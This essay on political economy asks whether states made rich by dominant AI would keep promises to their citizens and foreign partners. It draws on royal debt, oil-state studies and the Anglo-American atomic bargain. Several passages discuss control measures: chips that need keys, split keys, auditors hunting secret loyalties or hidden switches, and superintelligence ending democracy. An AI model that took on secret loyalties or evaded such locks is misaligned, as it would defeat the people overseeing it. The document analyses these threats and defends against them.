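*S* is the total amount of useful thinking, *H* is the human part and *A* is the AI part. *β* sets the relative weight of the two parts, and *ω* measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose *β* is 0.5, people supply 1 unit and AI supplies 100. The table shows what happens if people withdraw half their work.

| | *S* before | *S* after | Loss |
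|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs people (*ω* = −1) | 1.98 | 1.00 | 50% |
| AI can replace people (*ω* = 1) | 50.5 | 50.25 | 0.5% |

A strike would be devastating in the first case and barely noticeable in the second. The total would also be far larger in the second case, so competition would push companies and states toward AI that could replace people. Drago and Laine's remedy might delay full labor automation, perhaps for a long time. But once machines could do everything, tools that made people more productive would not restore their leverage.

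People could also hold something valuable other than their labor. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes giving each person a unique digital key that activates a portion of AI computing power. People could rent out their portion, and companies would need their consent to use it. If 30 percent of keyholders refused, 30 percent of the computing power that depended on the keys would stop, as work does in a strike.

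The technology seems feasible. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe chips that would shut down unless they regularly received a valid digital signature. They intend these chips mainly to prevent smuggling, and they admit the controls would not be perfectly secure.

The keys come closer than any dividend to replacing the leverage people now get from work, because they would let people stop something the government needs. But they would be easier to take away than a person's ability to work, since whoever designs the chips decides whether they need a key. Chips wear out after several years, so a government that controlled a chip factory could gradually end the keyholders' leverage by leaving the lock out of the next generation. The keyholders would have to withhold their consent as soon as they discovered the plan, while most of the country's computing power still required it.

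### Machines that refuse illegal orders

A government that can't use its machines illegally is less dangerous, even if its citizens have nothing to withhold from it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents working in government and other high-stakes settings should obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would loyally serve the official it works for but refuse orders to break those laws. O'Keefe and colleagues think current models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so programmers no longer need to translate each statute into code, as earlier writers imagined they would.

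An army of machines that reliably followed the law could be a stronger check than a human army. Soldiers may obey an illegal order because they fear prison, want a promotion or are simply following their comrades, and none of these pressures would apply to the machines. A president who wanted to use the army to cancel an election would have to alter the machines first, which might take long enough for someone to notice.

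He could also try to change the law. After Chávez's allies filled Venezuela's Supreme Court, the court blocked the work of an opposition legislature. Machines that followed the law would have had no obvious reason to treat its rulings as invalid, and might have helped carry them out. A machine that judged for itself which rulings were legitimate could resist such a court, but it would then have a political power that nobody had given it.

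Human staff could provide a second safeguard if, for example, the law required human judges in every court and a human officer's approval for any use of force. These people could refuse, but only if they had time to think. +972 magazine reported that some Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by the Lavender AI system, an account the Israeli military disputed. People who approve thousands of machine decisions a day can end up approving them without real review. Employing them would also cost money, which a government could save by repealing the rule.

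States sometimes deliberately build machines that depend on people. Launching an American nuclear missile, for example, takes several people, so no officer can do it alone. But the president can order a launch alone, so this safeguard can stop a rogue officer but not him. A democratic version would require consent from people the president could not dismiss, such as judges and opposition leaders. Each might hold part of a digital key needed to retrain the army's machines or make them use force inside the country.

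Hadshar warned Qureshi that safeguards can move power to someone else. Auditors could search AI systems for secret loyalties, which would make it harder for a company's boss to stage a coup. But they would also find any hidden switch the company had installed to stop a government from misusing its systems. Giving the government more authority over AI companies would strengthen the government against them. Splitting the key to an AI system among several holders reduces this problem because each holder can block an action but not take one alone. Someone would still have to build the lock and guard the machines, though, and a ruler who controlled those people could replace the lock.

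### Before the money arrives

Each of these safeguards would be easier to set up while a government still needs its people. Evidence from resource-rich countries gives some support for acting early. Botswana held its first general election in 1965, two years before prospectors found its first large diamond deposit. Diamonds have often supplied a third or more of government revenue since then, but the country has kept holding elections. In October 2024, after a slump in diamond sales, the party that had governed since independence lost the election, and the president handed over power within days.

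Like Norway, Botswana still needed its people to staff its offices and army, so early institutions have never had to work in a state that could do without its people's labor. Botswana's voters removed the ruling party only when diamond money was short. A government whose AI income never fell might not face the same challenge from voters.

Acting early would help most if it changed who controlled the machines. A constitutional amendment that promised every citizen a dividend would still need someone to enforce it. Police officers, soldiers and engineers could refuse to install automated forces until courts and legislatures held their own keys to them. They can make that demand only while the government needs them for the installation. After that, courts and legislatures would have to guard their keys without help from a strike or a mutiny.

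## Would such a state's promises to other states still bind?

Suppose one country is racing to build the most capable AI and asks others for chip-making machines, electricity or military bases. In return, its leaders promise that once the country is dominant, they will give the helpers part of the income or a say over the AI systems. The helpers deliver first and collect later, from a government that may no longer need them. People who lent money to kings took a similar risk, and some of the best-known research on believable promises is about them.

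### How Parliament made royal debts believable

England's Stuart kings were bad borrowers. In 1617 James I raised almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but kept the principal, and each year he forced the lenders to renew the loan. They did not get their money back until 1628. In 1672 his grandson Charles II suspended payment on more than a million pounds of debt.

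Investors became far more willing to lend to the English government after the Glorious Revolution replaced James II with William III and Mary II. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) tried to explain why. A ruler can make promises believable by building a reputation for keeping them, or by accepting limits that stop him from breaking them. North and Weingast argue that reputation alone often failed, because kings at risk of losing a war cared little about whether they could borrow the next year.

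In an example with invented numbers, a king owes 100, and repaying it would let him keep borrowing on terms worth 10 a year to him. If he values next year's income at 95 percent of this year's, those future loans are worth 190 today, so he repays. If he may soon lose his throne, he might value next year's income at only 60 percent. The future loans are then worth 15, so he defaults.

A king could also risk a bad reputation with one group of lenders once he had found another. North and Weingast mention Edward I of England, who confiscated the wealth of the Jews after Italian merchants began operating on a larger scale. Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a military order that also acted as bankers. A dominant AI state would resemble these two kings more than a king who was losing a war. Even a patient state could see no value in keeping the trust of partners it had replaced.

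Under the settlement after 1688, only Parliament could raise new taxes, the king had less income of his own, and Parliament gained the right to check how he had spent its money. He could no longer dismiss judges for ruling against him. From 1694 the lenders' own company, the Bank of England, managed the government's loans. It could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent, and it would have had to stop payments immediately if the government stopped paying it. The threat of removal reinforced these limits, and it was credible because two kings had lost their thrones within forty years.

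The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3 percent of national income to around 40 percent. It paid 14 percent interest on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, but by the 1730s it was paying 3 percent. Lenders who fear default demand higher interest, so falling rates during such heavy borrowing suggest they had come to trust the government.

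These limits depended on the king's needs. William accepted them partly because Parliament would pay for his war against France. North and Weingast think England would very likely have developed differently if the Crown had controlled a standing army. James II did have a sizable army in 1688, but some of its senior officers deserted to William. A king with an army of machines that could not desert might have kept his throne and gone on cheating his lenders.

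In *The Democratic Advantage* (2003), Kenneth Schultz and Barry Weingast applied the argument to long rivalries between states. Britain had a smaller population than France but could borrow more cheaply, which helped it win their wars between 1688 and 1815. They made a similar case about the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. A government that needs to borrow has a selfish reason to keep the institutions that make lenders trust it. It would lose that reason if AI income covered all its spending, including on wars.

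### Lenders needed allies in Parliament

A parliament that can block a default will do so only if its members want to. In *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, Stasavage (2002) argues that several bodies with the power to block a decision are neither necessary nor sufficient for a believable promise. Most members of the English Parliament were landowners, and few directly represented the London financiers who had lent the government money. Default would have let landowners pay less land tax, so giving Parliament more power could have made default more likely.

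Stasavage argues that the lenders were repaid because they belonged to a larger coalition, the Whig party, whose members took a common line on religion, foreign policy and finance. Suppose a parliament of 100 has 15 members who have lent to the government and 85 landowners who would gain from default. If 40 of the landowners care more about religious toleration or the war with France, they can vote for repayment in exchange for the lenders' votes on those issues, which gives repayment a majority of 55. The bargain lasts only if the landowners keep their side of it, and Whig leaders had ways of making their members vote together.

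If this is right, lenders should have trusted the government more when the Whigs were in charge. Stasavage (2007), in *Partisan politics and public debt*, reports statistical evidence that they did. On his account, Britain's credit became secure only when the Whigs began a long period in power in 1715, almost three decades after the constitution changed.

Stasavage found a similar pattern elsewhere in Europe, which he summarizes in the University of Oxford's *Parliamentary Culture and Public Credit*. City-states could borrow early and cheaply, largely because their lenders also dominated the town councils. Larger states with active parliaments had, on average, no better access to credit than those with weak parliaments or none. In France in 1715, one proposal to limit the king's power was meant to make it easier to repudiate his debts. In his book on the two countries, Stasavage doubts that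 English-style institutions would have made the French government more trustworthy, given who would have controlled them.

Foreign governments that rely on a sharing promise would have even less support in the dominant state's legislature than the London financiers had, because they can't sit in it or vote for its members. They would need domestic allies who lose something if the promise is broken. These might be companies with customers abroad, generals who want foreign bases or citizens with family in the partner countries. Full labor automation could reduce the number of such allies, since a state that made everything at home would have fewer exporters and a robot army might not need many bases.

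Partner states could improve their chances of being paid by making their claims hard to separate from those of citizens. Dutch investors bought British government debt in the eighteenth century, and Parliament could not easily have defaulted on it without hurting British investors too. Similarly, a single AI fund might pay foreigners and citizens under the same formula, so that reducing the payments would hurt voters. The legislature could still write an exception for foreigners, but it would have to do so openly.

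### What a leader risks by breaking the promise

The arguments of North and Weingast and of Stasavage fit into one calculation. Suppose a leader gains 30 by breaking a sharing promise and loses 100 if people remove him from office for it. Let *r* be the probability that people *can* remove him, and *w* the probability that they *want* to over this breach. His expected loss is 100 × *r* × *w*, and he keeps the promise if that is more than 30.

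| | *r* | *w* | Expected loss | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound checks, and voters object to the breach | 0.9 | 0.7 | 63 | Yes |
| Hollow checks, and voters object | 0.3 | 0.7 | 21 | No |
| Sound checks, but voters profit from the breach | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18 | No |

In the second row, elections still take place but rarely remove anyone. Even if everyone wanted the leader gone, his expected loss from breaking the promise would only equal his gain. In the bottom row, the constitution works perfectly, and the promise fails because voters would rather keep the money. Repairing the country's courts and elections would not help its partners in that case. Ineffective checks might even help them if the leader wanted to share the money and the public did not, because he could ignore the public.

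A larger prize also makes the promise harder to keep. If breaking it brought the leader 70 instead of 30, the promise would fail in all three rows. Control over the most powerful AI systems could easily be worth more to a leader than anything earlier leaders gained by breaking a treaty.

Political scientists call the domestic penalty a leader faces for breaking their word an *audience cost*. James Fearon (1994) introduced the idea to explain why a democracy's threats might be more believable than a dictatorship's. In a survey experiment by Michael Tomz (2007), Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and backed down than of one who had stayed out from the start. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) replied that leaders seldom make such clear threats and that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency. Jessica Weeks (2008) argued that some dictators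 face audience costs too, because party colleagues can remove them. In the most relevant study, Stephen Chaudoin (2014) asked Americans about trade agreements. People with firm views on trade cared little whether a policy broke an agreement, while people without firm views disapproved of the breach. Voters who expected to profit from keeping AI income at home would probably have firm views, and so care little about breaking an agreement to share it.

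Past promises give reason to worry about *w*. In 2018 Donald Trump pulled the United States out of the nuclear agreement that his predecessor had made with Iran. Nobody removed him for it, and many of his voters had wanted him to do it. In 1970 the United Nations set rich countries a target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. In 2024 only four members of the OECD's group of donors reached it, though nearly all the others have free elections. The aid figure was only a target, and the United States never accepted it, so falling short is not quite the same as breaking a promise. But voters had many chances to punish their governments for missing it.

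Voters in a dominant AI state might be more generous because sharing income would hurt them less. If national income grew tenfold and the state gave 5 percent of it away, its people would still have 9.5 times as much as before. But wealth doesn't make control easier to share. If foreign governments could veto some uses of an AI system, the veto would restrict the country just as much however rich it became. The state is therefore more likely to keep a promise of money than a promise of control, even though partners who fear it may care more about control.

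### What oil exporters sign

States that live on resource rents offer some evidence of what happens to international commitments when a government can do without them. In *Oil and International Cooperation*, Ross and Voeten (2015) tested whether countries that depend on oil exports join fewer international organizations, using data from 1970 to 2006. They compared each country with itself over time and controlled for anything that affected all countries in a given year, such as the end of the Cold War. They also separated organizations that require almost nothing of their members from "costly" ones, which can make binding decisions or put pressure on members.

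Countries joined fewer costly organizations as oil made up more of their exports, and they were less willing to accept the authority of international courts. Leaving out all fifteen Middle Eastern countries made the effect on membership larger. Exports other than oil tended to go with more cooperation. In one test, Ross and Voeten compared the effect of being a major oil exporter, meaning that oil makes up at least half of exports, with the effect of being a democracy:

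| | Major oil exporter | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Costly organizations joined | −0.92 | +0.36 |
| Acceptance of international courts, 0 to 100 | −3.76 | +1.62 |
| Index of wider political ties, such as treaties and embassies | −3.11 | +1.54 |

The effect of oil is more than twice as large as democracy's in every row, but both effects on membership are small. The average country belonged to about 31 costly organizations, and being a major oil exporter meant belonging to about one fewer. The gap between the two effects also depends on how oil and democracy are measured. When Ross and Voeten used sliding scales for both, typical differences in each had about equal effects, 0.28 of an organization for oil and 0.25 for democracy.

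Ross and Voeten think oil exporters sign fewer agreements because they have less need for what membership brings, not because they are less democratic. The pattern remains after accounting for how democratic each country is. Most governments accept outside rules partly to reassure foreign investors and get their goods into foreign markets. Oil exporters can usually get investment and market access without making promises, because investors will take unusual risks for oil and most countries need it too much to impose tariffs on it. Even while Sudan was fighting a war in Darfur and was under United Nations sanctions, state oil companies from China, India and Malaysia invested so heavily that the country tripled its oil production.

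Investment treaties suggest that oil exporters are using a strong bargaining position rather than acting out of dislike for international law. Many such treaties let a foreign company take a dispute to a World Bank tribunal instead of the host country's own courts. Oil exporters were less likely to accept the tribunal as the only place for arbitration when they were receiving the investment, but showed no clear reluctance when the treaty mainly protected their own investors abroad. Mexico took on more international commitments after oil prices fell in the 1980s. It joined the main world trade bodies and signed a free trade agreement with the United States and Canada, and oil fell from 80 to 10 percent of its exports.

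The political scientist Jeff Colgan gives more weight to domestic politics. In a discussion led by Cullen Hendrix, he said that oil income makes autocrats less accountable at home, which leaves them freer to act abroad, and that it also pays for weapons. Ross and Voeten's statistics can't entirely rule this out, because two countries with the same democracy score can differ in how much their rulers answer to the public. But Colgan was explaining why oil states start wars, and lack of accountability does not explain the pattern in the investment treaties nearly as well.

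This suggests that an AI state's promises abroad could weaken even if every check at home survived. A country with the best AI systems might attract investors and customers whatever treaties it signed. Still, a state can join an organization without obeying it. A government that refuses to sign a treaty has broken no promise, and it may be more honest than one that signs and cheats. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states keep most treaties largely because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. Ross and Voeten measured how much states were willing to promise, but the danger with a promise to share is that a state will promise a great deal and then not deliver.

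### Norway's votes and Venezuela's seizures

Ross and Voeten's democratic example is Norway. Its government applied to join the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, in 1967, and voters rejected membership in 1972, a year after the country began producing oil from the North Sea. The government applied again in 1992, and voters rejected membership again in 1994, when new fields had raised oil exports to record levels. Jonathon Moses and Anders Todal Jenssen, whom Ross and Voeten cite, argue that Norwegians could safely reject membership because Europe would never shut out their oil.

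Other explanations work at least as well for the 1972 referendum, when Norway had earned almost nothing from oil. Farmers and fishermen had their own reasons to oppose membership. Switzerland has also stayed out of the European Union, and it has no oil. Norway does cooperate in other ways. It applies most of the union's market rules without a vote on them, and in 2024 it gave a larger share of its income in aid than any other rich donor. In both referendums the government wanted to join and the voters refused, so a sound democratic check led to less international cooperation.

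*Expropriation*, in which a government seizes property or takes its value through new taxes and rules, is a closer parallel to breaking a sharing promise. A foreign company that builds an oil field on agreed terms can't move it elsewhere. The economist Raymond Vernon pointed out in 1971 that a host government bargains harder once the company has invested. Nathan Jensen and Noel Johnston (2011), whose model Ross and Voeten describe, explain that investors keep coming because the profits are high enough for them to accept a greater risk of losing everything. Governments with oil therefore lose less from a bad reputation.

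In an extreme case, Venezuela took over 1,087 private companies between 2004 and 2011, including the holdings of two large American oil firms. It said it would ignore an arbitration ruling in favor of one of them, ExxonMobil, and later left the World Bank's tribunal. Yet in 2011 its oil industry still attracted major new investment from both private and state-backed companies.

Domestic institutions seem to matter for expropriation. Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin (2011) studied the oil industry from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalize it when prices were high and when political institutions were weak. This matches the worked example, in which a bigger gain and a lower *r* both make a breach more attractive, and a dominant AI state might have both.

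### A promise that comes due too late

An oil company at least knows that the government will want the next field developed, but a promise to share AI's benefits comes due when the dominant state needs its partners least. *AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order*, a January 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that workers and foreign countries both have influence because somebody powerful depends on them economically. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, could end both kinds of dependence at once. The essay describes itself as fairly speculative.

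A country can be worse at making everything and still have a *comparative advantage*, meaning there are goods it can make while giving up less of other goods than its trading partners would. So the essay is not quite right that AGI would erode other countries' comparative advantage. Suppose a dominant state can produce either 100 units of software or 50 machine parts, so it gives up 2 units of software for each part. A small partner can produce either 2 units of software or 2 parts. If the partner makes 2 parts and sells them for 3 units of software, it ends up with 1 more unit than if it had made software itself. The dominant state also saves 1 unit, because it would have given up 4 to make the parts.

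Trade would continue because both sides gain from it, but the partner gains 50 percent and the dominant state only 1 percent. If the partner stopped trading to punish a broken promise, it would hurt itself far more than the dominant state. The essay's economics are loose, but it is still right that the partner would lose its leverage.

The dominant state might also find force more attractive. *AGI and War*, another LessWrong essay, notes that people now produce most of what is valuable, so a conqueror who kills them or drives them away destroys much of what he hoped to gain. If those people became economically unimportant, the land, minerals and power stations they owned would still be there after a war.

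The worked example can include all of this. Suppose voters would profit from the breach, as in its third case, but partners can retaliate.

| | When the leader signs | When the promise comes due |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people can remove him (*r*) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chance that they want to (*w*) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected loss at home | 18 | 6 |
| Loss from partners' retaliation | 40 | 5 |
| Total loss | 58 | 11 |
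| Gain from breaking the promise | 30 | 30 |

A leader who signs today may be sincere, since he would lose 58 by breaking the promise now. By the time he has to deliver, he would lose only 11. Partners who can calculate this will anticipate the change, so they should ask for something other than his word before they hand over what he needs.

Britain made a bargain of this kind over the atomic bomb. In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that their countries would pool their work on the bomb and that neither would use it against a third party without the other's consent. A year later they agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat. British scientists helped build the weapon at Los Alamos. In 1946 Congress barred the United States by law from sharing its atomic secrets. Most legislators had never heard of the wartime agreements, which the two leaders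 had kept secret.

American democracy was working normally when this happened, and the legislature itself ended the cooperation. Voters could hardly punish the breach, because they didn't know about it. In 1948 Britain also gave up its say over the use of the bomb, in return for a limited exchange of information. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after the Soviet launch of the first satellite had given the Americans a new reason to want help and Britain's own hydrogen bomb test had given it something to offer again.

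A partner's best chance to bargain over AI may therefore be now. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to bargain while the United States needs their help to stay ahead of China. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and imagines the United States then producing as much as 99 percent of the world's output. Forethought also argues in *AGI and World Government* that the less the leading project relies on others while its AI improves, the more powerful it will be compared with the rest of the world.

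Foreign countries also have less leverage over the dominant state than its own citizens do. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* points out that people who lose their economic role at home still have considerable political power, while whole countries outside the leading AI powers could lose both economic and political influence. The dominant state's citizens might even vote against the interests of foreign countries, because any income the state withheld from foreigners could go to its citizens instead.

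### Handing something over first

Some safeguards would work even if nobody in the dominant state could hold its leader to account. The simplest is collateral, an asset that partners hold and can keep if he breaks the promise. In the table above, he would keep his word if he stood to lose at least another 20 by breaking it. The asset could be gold or foreign currency in a partner's central bank, which the partner could freeze as Western governments froze Russia's reserves.

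Collateral has to be large compared with what the leader gains by breaking a promise, and few countries could hold enough to match the value of dominating the world's most important technology. The leader must also mind losing it, as a borrower minds losing the house he lives in. If the state's gold pays for public services and he no longer depends on the public, he may give it up without much regret.

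Shares in AI companies look like a better match, because their value would rise with the gains that partners want to share. They would also pay out without a new decision each year. But a foreign shareholder depends largely on the courts of the country where the company is based. If those courts no longer restrain the government, it can cancel the shares or tax away the dividends. A treaty might let the shareholder go to an outside tribunal, but the government could ignore the ruling, as Venezuela said it would in ExxonMobil's case. Shares therefore protect partners well only while domestic checks still work, and partners would need that protection most after those checks fail.

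Partners would be safer if the dominant state built data centers on their territory and put working copies of its best models there. It could not easily take these back, and they would remain useful even if it never sent anything else. But the copies would become outdated, which would matter most in a war, and the dominant state could install a hidden way to switch off the chips. Each additional copy would also increase the risk of theft, giving the state a respectable reason to refuse.

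Partners who want a say over the systems, and not only the income, would need to hold part of the controls. The United States and Britain tried a version of this with the Thor missiles, which the Americans supplied to British bases between 1959 and 1963. Launching a missile took two keys, one held by each country's officers. Britain could therefore enforce its veto, unlike the one it had on paper over the bomb. A group of states could divide the digital keys to an AI system in the same way.

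That arrangement fails if one member secretly builds a second system without the locks, because the others would then have control only over an obsolete one. They would need inspectors in that member's data centers and chip factories, and they would have to be able to respond before the new system was ready.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that the United States must win because whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. A government that believes this has a strong reason to keep its lead, and its partners have an equally strong reason to want part of the control before it gains that advantage. The leading state is most likely to agree to share control when it can't win without its partners. Its own legislature would probably have to approve the transfer, so domestic checks might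 still matter at the start even if the safeguard could later survive without them.

Countries can also avoid handing over everything at once. If a partner supplied chip-making machines in ten batches and received a tenth of its share after each, it would never risk more than one batch. But the dominant state has no reason to pay for the last batch after receiving it. A partner who expects that won't send the last batch, which gives the state less reason to pay for the ninth, and the same reasoning can undo every earlier exchange. The arrangement is more likely to last if the machines keep needing spare parts and repairs, so that neither side can tell which delivery will be the last. The arrangement would end when the dominant state's own AI could make the parts.

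Anton Leicht, who studies how countries without leading AI companies could keep some influence, told 80,000 Hours that most of them will by default get the risks of AI and few of the benefits. He wants them to secure a stake in the supply chain and in whatever international order follows. If they can't keep that leverage, he suggests that allies might build a leading model for around $500 billion. The money would be wasted if the model fell far behind, but if it kept up, the allies would not need the dominant state to share.

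None of these safeguards would work against a state strong enough to take back whatever it had given. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes this extreme case, in which whoever controls the first superintelligence can defeat any opposition, whether a democracy or a dictatorship built it. Gold in a foreign vault and data centers on foreign soil would then be safe only as long as the dominant state chose to leave them there. A less dominant state would still have something to lose by seizing them, especially if a rival AI power or a few nuclear-armed states could make the attempt dangerous.
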